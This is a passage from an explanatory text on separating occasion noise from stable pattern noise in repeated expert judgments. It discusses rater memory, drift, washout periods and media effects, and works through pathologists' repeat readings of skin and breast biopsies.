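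The intraclass correlation falls when the cases are more alike, as doctors' reliability does on a ward of similar patients. In Gwet's cholesterol example, it is 0.97 for a group of people whose levels have a standard deviation of about 26. The same laboratory would score 0.58 if the standard deviation were 5.

Authors also calculate retest reliability in different ways. For the pupil measurements of 28 patients, the University of York notes divide the variance between patients by the sum of that variance and the occasion variance, which gives 0.80 for one observer's repeated readings. But an observer's lasting reaction to a particular patient is also the same in both readings. Including the variance from these reactions gives 0.82, the self-correlation that the ceiling formula needs. The correlation between different observers, ignoring differences in their average level, is 0.73. Dividing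 this by 0.82 gives a correlation of about 0.89 between the observers' long-run views of the patients.

The standard deviation of the differences is the easiest of the four to connect to noise, since it is √2 times the occasion noise. According to Bland and Altman, 95 percent of pairs of readings should differ by less than 2.77 times the occasion noise. In the invented sentencing retest, the limit would be 3.9 years. In the ultrasound study, two readings by the same observer should nearly always be within 1.13 cm of each other, and two readings by different observers within 1.68 cm. These limits assume that errors follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for prison sentences because they can't go below zero.

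### How few repeats are too few

Estimating a variance takes many more repeats than estimating an average. Springate's simulations used a true error of 0.5 mm and drew 5,000 samples of each size. With five repeated cases, 95 percent of the estimates fell between 0.08 and 0.88 mm, and with ten they fell between 0.19 and 0.81 mm. The range narrowed quickly up to 25 or 30 cases, the minimum Springate recommends. With 100 cases, it was 0.43 to 0.57 mm.

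Bland's *How can I decide the sample size for a repeatability study?* gives a formula for choosing the number of cases in a repeat test. If n cases are each read twice, the margin of error for occasion noise is about 1.96 / √(2n) as a fraction of the estimate. Estimating occasion noise to within 20 percent takes 48 cases, and to within 10 percent takes 192. The page gives 97 and 386 instead because its last step drops the factor of 2 from the formula.

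A margin of 20 percent in the noise is about 40 percent in the variance, and the subtraction uses the variance. Bland's *What is the standard error of the within-subject standard deviation, sw?* describes the usual method for the confidence interval of a variance. If the invented sentencing retest had covered only 25 pairs of sentences, this method would put the occasion variance between 1.2 and 3.8. Even if the pattern variance were known to be exactly 5.8, occasion noise could account for as little as a fifth of it or as much as two thirds, and stable pattern noise could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1 years.

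The rate at which a rater reverses categories is no easier to estimate. Two reversals in 20 repeated cases suggest a rate of 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1 to 32 percent. A rater with no reversals in 20 cases might still have a true rate of 14 percent, since one in twenty raters with that rate would have no reversals in the test.

For a fixed number of readings, repeating more cases is usually better than repeating the same cases more often. Gwet calculated that two to four readings per case give the most precise estimate of the intraclass correlation if its true value is above 0.5, and four or five if it is lower. The repeated cases also have to resemble ordinary ones. An organisation that repeats only its disputed files will mostly repeat borderline cases, and so overestimate how often its experts reverse themselves in daily work.

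## How memory, drift and changed conditions distort a repeat test

A repeat test separates occasion noise from stable pattern noise correctly only if a rater's two judgments of a case differ through temporary errors alone and the second error is independent of the first. Real tests often fail one of these conditions. Any error in the occasion variance then causes an equal and opposite error in the stable pattern variance, because the two add up to the pattern variance. In the invented retest of the sentencing survey, for example, the pattern variance of 5.8 was made up of an occasion variance of 2.0 and a stable pattern variance of 3.8.

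### When raters remember their first answer

Suppose the judges recognise 40 percent of the offenders in the second round and give them the same sentences as before. The difference for those cases is zero, so the average squared difference drops from 4 to 2.4. The investigators would calculate an occasion variance of 1.2 and a stable pattern variance of 4.6. Memory makes the judges look more consistent than they are, so the test gives a lower limit for occasion noise and an upper limit for stable pattern noise.

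In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), three pathologists examined a set of slides and two weeks later received 120 slides, half of which they had seen before. They correctly recognised 26, 22 and 24 of the 60 old slides, or 40 percent overall. After four weeks they recognised 31 percent. Random guessing would also identify some old slides correctly, so these rates overstate what the pathologists remembered.

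Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, also counted false alarms. Thirty-three radiologists each interpreted ten chest X-rays without knowing that a memory test would follow. After a median of 35 hours, they saw follow-up X-rays of six of the same patients, mixed with X-rays of six new ones. They said they remembered 50 percent of the old patients and 20 percent of the new ones. If radiologists who don't recognise a patient still say "yes" a fifth of the time, they truly recognised (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 37 percent, of the old patients. With the same guessing rate, the pathologists' 40 percent would fall to 25 percent, and their 31 percent to about 14.

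Radiologists are rarely sure that they have seen an image before. Ryan, Haygood and colleagues (2011), in *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations*, showed chest X-rays to 24 experienced radiologists and then, after a short interval, a second set in which half the images were new. At the two centres, the radiologists marked an average of 2.5 and 4.9 of the 20 repeated images as definitely seen before, close to what random answers would give. They showed memory of the images mainly in their less confident answers, and they best recognised images with striking abnormalities.

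Recognising an image distorts a repeat test only if the reader also remembers the earlier answer, which sometimes happens. The radiologist Tamara Haygood describes an example in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018). While looking for lung nodules in a colleague's experiment, Haygood found two on an X-ray and was about to move on, but remembered having found three the first time and kept looking until the third turned up.

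Raters may also be influenced by a first reading they don't remember. Haygood and Evans recount an accidental experiment by the imaging researcher M. Kallergi, in which two readers interpreted whole-body scans of patients with thyroid cancer, then read them again with extra high-resolution images of the head and neck. Kallergi had planned a gap between the two rounds but went out of town, and the readers finished the second round within two days. They insisted they hadn't remembered the cases. Kallergi had them repeat the second round a month later, and the new results differed significantly from both earlier sets, which resembled each other. Unnoticed memory is the most likely explanation, because the second round's results resembled the first's even though it used the same images as the third. However, there were only two readers, and their judgment may have changed during the month.

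Memory can also add disagreement between readings, which makes occasion noise look too large. Haygood and Evans point out that someone who recognises an image may try so hard to avoid bias that they reject an answer they would otherwise have given. A rater can also mistake one case for another and repeat an answer that belongs to a different patient. Both errors are probably less common than copying a remembered answer, but nobody has measured how common they are.

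The best way to detect whether readers remember cases is to mix new cases of the same kind into the second round. Brunye, Konold and colleagues (2023), in *Do Physicians Remember Cases?*, did this with 48 trainee pathologists, who reviewed five repeated and five new breast biopsies between 9 and 39 months after the first round. Some trainees' repeated cases were new to others, so differences between the biopsies could not explain the result. If the trainees had remembered the repeated cases, they should have read them faster, with more confidence or with less difficulty than the new ones. There was no significant difference in any of the three.

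### Two weeks or two months

The washout period is the time left between readings so that raters forget the first. Laboratories that replace the microscope with digital images of whole slides usually wait two weeks, as the College of American Pathologists recommends. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2022) updated that guideline in *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* and kept the two-week minimum between a pathologist's readings of the glass and digital slides. They acknowledge that nobody has designed a study to find the best interval for this purpose.

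One comparison covered 14 studies in which pathologists read the same cases on glass slides and as digital scans. Agreement between the two readings averaged 93.2 percent when the washout, the gap between readings, was two to eight weeks, and 93.3 percent when it was longer. If memory were raising agreement, agreement should have been higher after the shorter gap. But the studies used different pathologists, cases and scanners, and neither average includes a washout under two weeks.

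A real effect of memory would also have been hard to detect. Suppose that, without memory, pathologists would disagree with themselves on 7 percent of slides, but that they copy a remembered answer on a quarter of all slides. Disagreement would fall to about 5 percent, and a gap of two points could easily be hidden by the differences among 14 dissimilar studies. A laboratory checking whether its scanner is safe can tolerate that error, but an investigator measuring occasion noise would underestimate it by a quarter.

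Evidence on memory itself favours a longer wait. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, report that conscious memory of X-rays was slightly better than chance after a few minutes to a few days and had gone after 50 days. They suggest a gap of seven weeks. In the 68 radiology experiments they reviewed where memory could affect the results, the median gap was 14 days, six experiments had no gap, and the reports of 16 did not mention one. Practice still varies. Of two studies published in 2026, *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* had a gap of one week between readings, and *Bringing light to the reading room* had a gap of more than six months.

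### Hidden repeats

Investigators can also keep raters from knowing that a case is a repeat, as the British Hypertension Society's training film does with its duplicated blood pressure recordings. Each recording shows a gauge with a pulse on the soundtrack, and the recordings are so similar that observers cannot recognise a repeat and copy their earlier answer.

Many medical images are just as forgettable. Haygood once used a dictation system that let a radiologist reopen an X-ray a second or so after finishing the report. Several times Haygood dictated a second report on the same essentially normal chest X-ray without noticing, until an administrator called to ask which one to keep. A colleague replied, "Oh, we all do that." But Haygood also recognised a forearm X-ray after four years, because a tumour had visibly enlarged the channel that carries an artery into the bone, so no practical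 washout period would have been long enough to forget that image.

To hide repeats, investigators can relabel the cases, shuffle them and mix them with new ones. Shuffling matters because recognising one image can prompt a reader to recognise the next if the order is unchanged. Ryan and colleagues advise leaving out images with obvious incidental abnormalities, but the unremarkable cases that remain may be harder or easier to judge consistently than the full range that experts see at work.

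When radiology researchers compare two kinds of image, they often have half the readers start with one kind and half with the other, so that any benefit from memory is shared equally. This counterbalancing makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't correct an estimate of occasion noise, because every reader's second answers are still too close to the first.

### Drift

Drift enters the differences between readings along with the passing errors:

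average of (first judgment − second judgment)² / 2 = occasion variance + average of (lasting change)² / 2

The test then gives an upper limit for occasion noise and a lower limit for stable pattern noise. Subtracting each rater's average change removes a uniform shift, but not a change that affects only some cases. Suppose Doctor A learns that surgical patients now go home earlier and lowers the estimates for them by two days. If half the patients are surgical, the plain formula adds (4 + 0) / 2 / 2 = 1.0 of spurious variance to A's occasion variance. A's average change is a drop of one day, and subtracting it leaves a change of −1 day for surgical patients and +1 day for the others, which still adds 0.5.

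Judgments can drift quickly when the material is new. As radiologists worked through the CT images in *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, they increasingly disliked those made with one setting of a new algorithm. If one of those images were repeated late in the study, its second rating would predictably be less favorable than its first.

The usual sign of drift is a shift in the overall pattern of answers, but some summary measures miss it. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart. Their average accuracy at telling cancers from normal images was 0.73 in the first round and 0.72 in the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their skill as a group evidently hadn't changed. But this measure depends only on how each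 radiologist ranks the images, so it would stay the same if everyone became more suspicious and raised every rating by the same amount. Average ratings would reveal that shift, but they could stay steady if some raters became stricter while others relaxed.

Further readings help to tell drift from memory. Either could explain why the first two rounds in Kallergi's experiment agreed and the third differed. A fourth round after another month would partly separate them. If the readers had merely forgotten their first answers, the fourth round should differ from the third about as much as the third did from the first. If their judgment was drifting steadily, the fourth round should be closer to the third than to the first.

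### Glass slides, digital slides and the word "intra-observer"

A changed slide, screen or instrument has the same effect on the estimate as drift. But pathologists routinely use "intra-observer" for comparisons between one person's glass and digital readings. Evans and colleagues do so in their guideline, and *Lost in digitization* (Kusta, Rift and colleagues, 2022) treats agreement between the two media as another name for intra-observer variability. Using the same pathologist makes sense when testing a scanner, since two pathologists might disagree for reasons unrelated to the image, but the resulting figure mixes occasion noise with the effect of the medium.

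A Ugandan study shows how far apart the two can be. Semwanga, Serubugo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*, had two pathologists judge 100 breast specimens under the microscope and, two weeks later, from digital images. Neither pathologist read any slide twice in the same medium. On whether the specimen showed cancer, their glass and digital answers matched in 97 and 93 percent of cases. On whether cancer had invaded the lymphatic vessels, the kappas were only 0.38 and 0.07. (A summary table in the same paper gives 0.76 for this feature, which fits neither pathologist's result.)

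The study's other figures show that the pathologists were not as erratic about invasion as those kappas would suggest if read as ordinary intra-observer agreement. Given how often each pathologist reported invasion, the kappas imply that one changed the answer on about 32 slides and the other on about 40, an average of 36. But the two disagreed with each other on only 14 slides under the microscope and 28 on screen. Raters in unchanged conditions can't, on average, disagree with themselves more than with one another, so passing variation could have changed an average of at most 14 answers between two microscope readings and 28 between two screen readings.

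A glass-to-digital comparison uses one reading of each kind, so it includes half the self-disagreement of each medium. Variation from one reading to the next can therefore explain at most 7 + 14 = 21 of the 36 changed answers. The other 15 or more point to a lasting difference between glass and digital readings, though with 100 slides the figures are rough. One pathologist also reported invasion more often on the digital slides (55) than on the glass ones (39). Semwanga and colleagues suggest this was because their static images did not let the pathologists move through the tissue at different depths and magnifications.

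In *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy* (2014), Gavrielides, Conway and colleagues use the clearer term "intermodality agreement" for agreement between one pathologist's readings in two media. To keep other conditions constant, they had all eight pathologists work in the same office, with the same microscope, monitor and lighting. Measuring the effect of the medium separately also requires a second glass reading. Disagreement between the two glass readings measures occasion noise, and any extra disagreement between glass and digital comes from the medium.

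The same confusion can arise without any new technology. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, four neuroradiologists read brain scans in a brightly lit room and again, more than six months later, in a dim one. All four used the bright room first, so any lasting change in their judgment over those months would look like an effect of the lighting.

### One sitting, special care and hard cases

When both readings of a case fall in the same session, session noise cancels out of the difference between them, so the estimate of occasion noise is too low. Any effect of the session on particular cases then counts as stable pattern noise. The hidden repeats in the blood pressure film have this limitation if observers watch it in one session. They keep memory of the first reading from affecting the second, but they can't show whether an observer would hear the same sounds differently a week later.

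Repeating the cases in the same order creates a similar problem even when the sessions are months apart. Haygood and Evans describe an analysis of reader experiments in which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers spent less time per case as they went on. In sessions of 60 or 100 cases, but not in those of 27 or 50, readers also either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms towards the end. A case that comes ninetieth in both sessions gets a hurried reading both times, so the effect of its position looks like the reader's lasting opinion of the case. If the second session uses a new random order, that variation counts as occasion noise, as it should.

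Raters who know that someone is checking them may take more care than usual, which would make occasion noise smaller than in daily work. Others may take less care because no patient or defendant depends on the answer. Investigators can avoid both problems by hiding repeat cases in the ordinary workload.

The choice of cases can distort the result in the same way. According to PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, researchers in a large American study chose relatively difficult specimens and warned that this might exaggerate the error rate. Difficult cases also inflate reversal rates, but readers can correct for this if investigators report clear and borderline cases separately. Suppose pathologists reverse themselves on 2 percent of clear cases and 30 percent of borderline ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give a reversal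 rate of 16 percent. If only a tenth of everyday cases are borderline, the rate in daily work is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 percent.

### Setting limits with two tests

| Violation | Estimate of occasion noise | Estimate of stable pattern noise | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater repeats a remembered answer | Too low | Too high | Rater reads repeated cases faster than new ones; self-agreement falls as the interval grows |
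| Rater deliberately departs from a remembered answer | Too high | Too low | Self-agreement is worse on cases the rater recognises than on similar ones |
| Drift | Too high | Too low | Answers shift in one direction; neighbouring readings agree better than distant ones |
| Changed slide, image or instrument | Too high | Too low | Many raters change the same cases in the same way; self-agreement is below agreement between raters |
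| Both readings in one session | Too low | Too high if the session affects cases unequally | Raters' averages move from day to day by more than momentary errors can explain |
| Unusual care | Too low for daily work | Uncertain | Raters reverse themselves more often on hidden repeats in routine work |
| Too many hard cases | Usually too high for daily work | Often too high as well | Reversal rates differ sharply between clear and borderline cases |

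Memory fades with time and drift builds up, so an investigator can use each to check the other. A test after a few days leaves little time for drift, and a test after many months leaves little memory. If both use the same raters and similar cases,

short-interval estimate ≤ occasion variance ≤ long-interval estimate

The short interval should still put the readings on different days. Otherwise its estimate remains a lower limit, but a needlessly loose one.

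Suppose the judges in the sentencing survey sentenced the same offenders again after two days, giving an occasion variance of 1.2, and resentenced a comparable set after a year, giving 2.6. Occasion noise would then account for 21 to 45 percent of the pattern variance of 5.8, leaving a stable pattern variance of 3.2 to 4.6. The investigators could conclude that most of the pattern noise was stable without knowing how much the judges remembered after two days or how much their views had changed in a year.

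The long-interval estimate may not be an upper limit on occasion variance if raters remember cases for longer than expected. With no drift and a true occasion variance of 2.0, judges who still repeated their earlier answers from memory in 30 percent of cases after a year would produce an estimate of 1.4. Pathologists who wait eight or nine months, as in the main repeat studies of skin and breast biopsies, run little risk of this with ordinary slides. Training between the readings can also make the estimate too low. If a course cuts a rater's occasion variance from 3.0 to 1.0, the estimate will be the average of the two, 2.0, plus any effect of drift. That total may be less than the 3.0 that applied at the first reading.

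The lower limit fails if something in the short test adds disagreement, such as a new screen or raters who avoid repeating themselves. Both limits can fail if judges concentrate harder in the two tests than they do in court, because their everyday occasion noise may then be above the whole range. Each limit also needs its own confidence interval, because the estimates vary by chance. With only 25 pairs of sentences and a true variance of 2.0, the short-interval estimate could easily be above the long-interval one. If the estimates are still the wrong way round with several hundred pairs, the assumptions behind at least one of the tests are wrong, and the investigator can't treat either figure as a limit.

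## Pathologists reading the same slide twice

The best-known figure for how well pathologists agree with themselves is a correlation of 0.61. Kahneman and three co-authors used it in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, reposted by Low (2018), to describe pathologists who had rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice. It goes back to *Expert judgment*, a 1974 paper by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Jason Collins, who compared the article with the paper for a blog post about noise, read the figure as 0.63. That is probably the better number, since Collins went to the source, but the difference is small. Passing causes account for 39 percent of the variance in a pathologist's ratings if the correlation is 0.61, and 37 percent if it is 0.63.

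More importantly, the figure doesn't show how closely different pathologists agree. Without that information, nobody can use a self-correlation to divide their disagreement into lasting and temporary parts. More recent studies have measured, on the same slides, how well pathologists agree with each other and with their own earlier readings.

### Skin biopsies, eight months apart

Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, tested 187 pathologists from ten American states who diagnosed skin lesions in their regular work. Three pathologists had given the first author's own skin biopsy three different diagnoses, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma, which prompted the study. The researchers chose 240 biopsies of moles and melanomas, prepared one glass slide of each, and divided the slides into five sets of 48.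 Each pathologist read one set under their own microscope, knowing only the patient's age, the type of biopsy and its location on the body.

At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again. Some read all 48 and others a subset of 36. The slides arrived in a new random order, and the researchers did not mention that they were the same ones. The pathologists received feedback on their readings only after the second round. The two rounds produced 5,112 pairs of readings.

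The pathologists could choose from 56 diagnostic terms, and they gave the average slide ten different ones. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 terms. Many of these differences would not affect the patient, so Elmore and colleagues sorted the terms into five classes by suggested treatment. Class I needs no further treatment. The suggested treatment is to cut out a margin of less than 5 millimetres for class II, 5 millimetres to 1 centimetre for class III, and at least 1 centimetre for classes IV and V. Class V may also need a lymph node biopsy and additional therapy.

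| Class and typical diagnosis | First readings | Second readings | Agreement with own first reading | Agreement with another pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 1,506 | 1,450 | 77% | 71% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 644 | 588 | 35% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma confined to the surface layer | 1,091 | 1,145 | 60% | 45% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 840 | 869 | 63% | 46% |
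| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 1,031 | 1,060 | 83% | 77% |
| All | 5,112 | 5,112 | 67% | 55% |

Overall, a pathologist's second reading fell in the same class as the first 67 percent of the time (kappa 0.57), while two different pathologists chose the same class 55 percent of the time (kappa 0.42). Pathologists therefore disagreed with themselves on 33 percent of slides and with one another on 45 percent, which makes occasion noise about 73 percent of system noise (33 / 45). Using one minus each kappa gives 74 percent (0.43 / 0.58). Given the confidence intervals of the two agreement rates, the share could be between about 66 and 80 percent.

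The other 27 percent combines level noise with stable pattern noise. Elmore and colleagues did not publish the figures for individual pathologists needed to separate the two. Some of that 27 percent must be level noise, so occasion noise makes up more than 73 percent of the pattern noise when agreement means choosing the same class.

Class II was the least stable. Of the 644 readings that began there, 227 stayed, 182 moved to class III and 170 moved to class I. Class II has a boundary on either side, so a small change in the pathologist's impression can move a slide either way. Class I and class V each have only one boundary, and many of their slides lie far from it. The occasion share was also highest for class II, at about 86 percent, and lowest for class IV, at about two thirds. Pathologists' differences over where thin invasive melanoma begins and ends seem more stable than their differences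 over what counts as a moderately abnormal mole.

### Drift and the size of the changes

The class totals barely changed over the eight months, so the pathologists as a group had not become much stricter or more lenient. No class gained or lost more than 1.1 percent of all readings. Changing the class of about 2 percent of the slides would have been enough to produce the new totals, but the pathologists changed the class of 33 percent. Of these 1,694 changes, 930 were to a more severe class and 764 to a less severe one. With the classes numbered from 1 to 5, the average rose by only 0.05, which accounts for less than half a percent of the average squared difference between readings.

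A large shared drift is therefore very unlikely, although the 33 percent may still include lasting changes in individual pathologists that cancelled out in the totals.

Counting agreement by class treats a move from class I to class II the same as a move from class I to class V. If we use the class numbers instead, the squared difference averages 0.79 between a pathologist's two readings and 1.22 between two pathologists. The occasion share then falls to 65 percent, because changes of mind tended to be smaller than disagreements between colleagues. Seventy percent of the changes were by one class, compared with 64 percent of the disagreements between pathologists.

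The difference is clearer for the most serious conflicts, in which one reading is invasive melanoma (class IV or V) and the other is something close to harmless (class I or II). These conflicts occurred in 3.8 percent of pairs of readings by the same pathologist and 6.5 percent of pairs by two different pathologists, an occasion share of 59 percent. Lasting differences between pathologists therefore make up about two fifths of this noise, compared with about a quarter overall.

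The class numbers give a correlation of 0.82 between a pathologist's first and second readings, and 0.73 between the readings of different pathologists. Dividing 0.73 by 0.82 gives a correlation of about 0.89 between the long-run views of two pathologists. The correlation of 0.82 is well above Einhorn's 0.61 or 0.63, but the skin slides were spread fairly evenly from harmless to dangerous, and a wide range of cases raises correlations.

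### How far the skin figures carry

The agreement rate between pathologists comes from all 187, but the repeat-reading rate comes from only the 118 who reread slides on glass. If those 118 were more careful than the rest, they probably also agreed with one another more than 55 percent of the time. If they agreed 58 percent of the time, for example, the occasion share would be 33 / 42, or 79 percent.

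In the second round, 11 pathologists read substitute slides that the researchers had cut from neighbouring tissue, because one of the five sets went missing in the post. Leaving these pathologists out changes self-agreement only from 66.9 to 67.1 percent.

The pathologists also worked under unusual conditions, with one slide per patient and no option to order further stains or ask a colleague. Extra evidence would probably reduce both kinds of disagreement, but perhaps not equally, so occasion noise could account for a larger or smaller share of the disagreement in a hospital.

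The study differs from daily work most in its mix of cases. The expert panel that set the reference diagnoses put only 10 percent of the slides in class I, while class I accounted for 83 percent of such biopsies in a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest. The published figures are an upper limit on how often pathologists would contradict themselves with that ordinary mix.

For slides that the panel put in class I, 92 percent of the pathologists' readings were also class I, and nearly all the others were class II or III. With these proportions, two readings of the same slide can conflict at most 15 percent of the time on average, and they conflict that often only if every slide is equally doubtful. The same calculation gives limits of 45 to 69 percent for the other four classes. Weighting the five limits by how common each class is in the health plan gives an overall limit of about 22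 percent for two different pathologists. Raters on average disagree with themselves no more than with one another, so this is also the limit for self-disagreement. The true rate is probably well below that, since some slides are clearer than others.

### Changing the definition of a stage

The researchers later used the same readings to study how changing a category's definition affects agreement. American pathologists stage melanomas using a manual that the American Joint Committee on Cancer periodically revises. Under the seventh edition, a melanoma was T1a, the earliest invasive stage, if it was no more than 1 millimetre thick, with no ulceration and no dividing cells in the deeper layer of the skin. The eighth edition lowered the limit to 0.8 millimetres and dropped the criterion of dividing cells, which pathologists find hard to recognise reliably in thin melanomas.

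In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, Elmore, Elder and colleagues (2018) applied both sets of rules to existing readings of 116 slides that the expert panel had judged to be invasive melanoma.

| | Self-agreement, 7th edition | Self-agreement, 8th edition | Agreement between pathologists, 7th edition | Agreement between pathologists, 8th edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1a | 59% | 64% | 41% | 51% |
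| T1b or higher | 74% | 77% | 67% | 69% |

All four rates rose, and agreement between pathologists on T1a rose by ten points. But each row covers a different set of slides before and after the change, because the new rules moved 19 slides from the higher group into T1a and four the other way. If the 19 were harder than the rest of the higher group but easier than the average T1a slide, moving them would raise the average in both groups even if agreement on each slide stayed the same.

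Averaging over all 116 slides avoids this problem. Self-agreement then rises from about 67 to 69 percent, and agreement between pathologists from about 55 to 58 percent. These gains are smaller than most of those in the table. The occasion share is 73 or 74 percent under both editions, so the new definition reduced lasting and passing disagreement in about the same proportion. Dropping an unreliable criterion removes the noise from a pathologist spotting a dividing cell one day and missing it the next. It also removes the lasting difference between pathologists who search hard for such cells and those who don't.

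### Breast biopsies

Before the skin study, many of the same researchers had run a similar test with breast biopsies in the B-Path study. In the part that used glass slides for both rounds, 49 pathologists each interpreted 60 specimens, one slide per case, and interpreted them again at least nine months later. The researchers again changed the order and did not tell the pathologists that the cases were the same.

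| Diagnosis | Agreement with own first reading | Agreement with another pathologist | Occasion share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 73% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer) | 53% | 43% | 82% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 70% |

The shares are close to those for skin and are again highest for the middle category. On these figures, if one pathologist diagnoses atypia in a woman's biopsy, a second pathologist will disagree 57 percent of the time. The first pathologist, looking at the slide again after nine months, would disagree with their own diagnosis 47 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement between two pathologists would therefore also appear if the same pathologist read the slide twice.

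These shares are uncertain. The interval for self-agreement on atypia is 47 to 59 percent, so the share could be anywhere from about 72 to 93 percent. For invasive cancer, both kinds of disagreement are so rare that, with an interval for self-agreement of 88 to 95 percent, the share could be anywhere from under half to all of the noise. As in the skin study, the comparison between pathologists included people who did not take part in the repeat readings.

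The researchers had also chosen more difficult specimens than pathologists usually see. Levitan (2016), in *Substantial Variation in Breast Biopsy Diagnoses for Atypia, DCIS Cases*, reported that an expert panel would confirm 92.3 percent of breast diagnoses in an ordinary mix of cases. The figure for skin is 82.8 percent. Both figures measure a pathologist's agreement with a panel, not with their own earlier reading, but comparing them with the test-set rates shows how much a deliberately difficult set overstates disagreement in the clinic.

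### Grading the same cancers again

After diagnosing invasive breast cancer, a pathologist grades it to help doctors choose the treatment. In the Nottingham system, the pathologist scores three features from 1 to 3: how far the cancer cells still form gland-like tubes, how irregular their nuclei look, and how many cells are dividing. The combined scores give a low, intermediate or high grade.

The researchers could study grading on 22 invasive cancers in the breast test. The 49 pathologists who used glass slides both times supplied 254 pairs of grades, about five each. They graded only slides they had diagnosed as invasive, which lowered the total. The comparison between pathologists included all 115 who used glass slides in the first round.

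| Glass slides | Agreement with own first score | Agreement with another pathologist | Occasion share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube formation | 84% | 71% | 55% |
| Irregular nuclei | 68% | 58% | 76% |
| Dividing cells | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Overall grade | 73% | 68% | 84% |

For the overall grade, the kappas were 0.57 and 0.48, which give nearly the same share, 83 percent, though sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 69 to 100 percent. Only one of the 22 cancers received the same grade from every pathologist who read it on glass in the first round, and eight received all three grades.

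Tube formation differs from the other two features. Pathologists repeated their own scores for it more reliably than for anything else, but nearly half of their disagreement with colleagues persisted from one reading to the next. They may have had fixed but different ideas of how much of a tumour must form tubes, or of what counts as a tube. A clearer written definition could reduce that disagreement. It would probably do less for counts of dividing cells, because pathologists chose which area of the slide to count. Choosing a different area on another day can change the count even if the definition stays the same.

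Another 41 pathologists read digital images of the slides in both rounds. They repeated their own overall grade 68 percent of the time, while different pathologists agreed on 60 percent of digital readings. The occasion share, which is the ratio of the two disagreement rates, was therefore about 80 percent. Another 82 pathologists switched between glass slides and digital images from one round to the next, and their two grades matched 63 percent of the time.

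Passing causes can't explain all of that disagreement. The pathologists who stayed with one medium changed 27 percent of their grades on glass and 32 percent on screen, an average of 29.5 percent. Those who switched between glass and screen changed 37 percent, so about 7 points probably come from the change of medium, although the intervals are wide. Pathologists tended to count more dividing cells on glass, where they could focus up and down through the tissue. For one cancer, nearly two thirds of them gave the highest score for dividing cells on glass, compared with 14 percent on screen.

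### Eight experts, one reading each

A repeat test takes a lot of work, and one of the most thorough recent studies of melanoma diagnosis did not include one. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked an international panel of eight experts, with a median of 34 years' experience, to classify scanned slides of 792 suspicious skin lesions as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or another diagnosis. The lesions came from consecutive patients at eight German university hospitals, so the mix of cases was close to that of ordinary practice in such clinics.

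All eight experts agreed on 53.5 percent of the lesions, and their overall kappa was 0.70. The kappa between pathologists in the American skin study was much lower, at 0.42, but their task was different. The eight experts used four broad categories, one of which covered every diagnosis other than a mole or melanoma. The American pathologists placed moles and melanomas on a five-step scale, and their test set had many borderline cases. For non-invasive melanoma alone, the eight experts' kappa was 0.43.

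The experts' totals show a large amount of level noise. The share of lesions that an expert called non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7 to 18.6 percent, or about 37 to 147 of the 792 lesions. The two experts at the extremes must therefore have disagreed on at least 110 lesions. Momentary errors largely average out over that many lesions, so they can't explain a fourfold difference. The share called invasive melanoma varied less, from 18.8 to 28.9 percent.

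The most experienced expert diagnosed invasive melanoma most often and non-invasive melanoma least often, probably because this expert placed the boundary between the two differently from the rest. The difference affected the final labels because Haggenmüller and colleagues adopted this expert's diagnosis for the 72 lesions on which no five experts agreed. The published dataset labels 37 of those lesions as invasive melanoma.

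No expert read any lesion twice, so the remaining disagreement, the pattern noise, can't be divided into lasting and temporary parts. According to the published figures, two experts disagreed on about 20 percent of the lesions. In a second reading, the experts could have changed, on average, anywhere from none to about 20 percent of their diagnoses. The American shares can't replace the missing second readings, because the panel had different experts, categories and cases. If the eight experts had each reread 50 randomly chosen lesions, the 400 pairs of readings would have been enough for a rough estimate of how often they changed their diagnoses.

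### Correcting each pathologist's level

If some pathologists consistently give higher readings than others, a laboratory could try to adjust their results. Varga, Diebold and colleagues (2012), in *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?*, tested this idea with Swiss pathologists. Ki-67 is a protein in dividing cells, and a stain makes it visible. Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells that carry it, and oncologists use the estimate to help decide whether a patient needs chemotherapy. The decision is usually clear below 5 percent or above 30 percent, so the estimate matters most in between.

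Fifteen pathologists estimated the percentage in three middle-grade tumours, by eye and by counting cells. Four months later they estimated it again in the same tumours and in three new ones. Several had consistently given higher or lower estimates than the group in the first round, so Varga and colleagues used the new tumours to calculate a correction factor for each pathologist. This was the ratio of the pathologist's readings to the group's average, and they applied it to the second readings of the original three tumours.

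The correction reduced the spread of readings only slightly. Relative to the group's average, the standard deviation fell from 30.4 to 27.8 percent for estimates by eye and from 24.1 to 22.5 percent for counts, which are reductions in variance of 16 and 13 percent. For individual tumours and methods, the spread in percentage points narrowed in six comparisons and widened in the other six.

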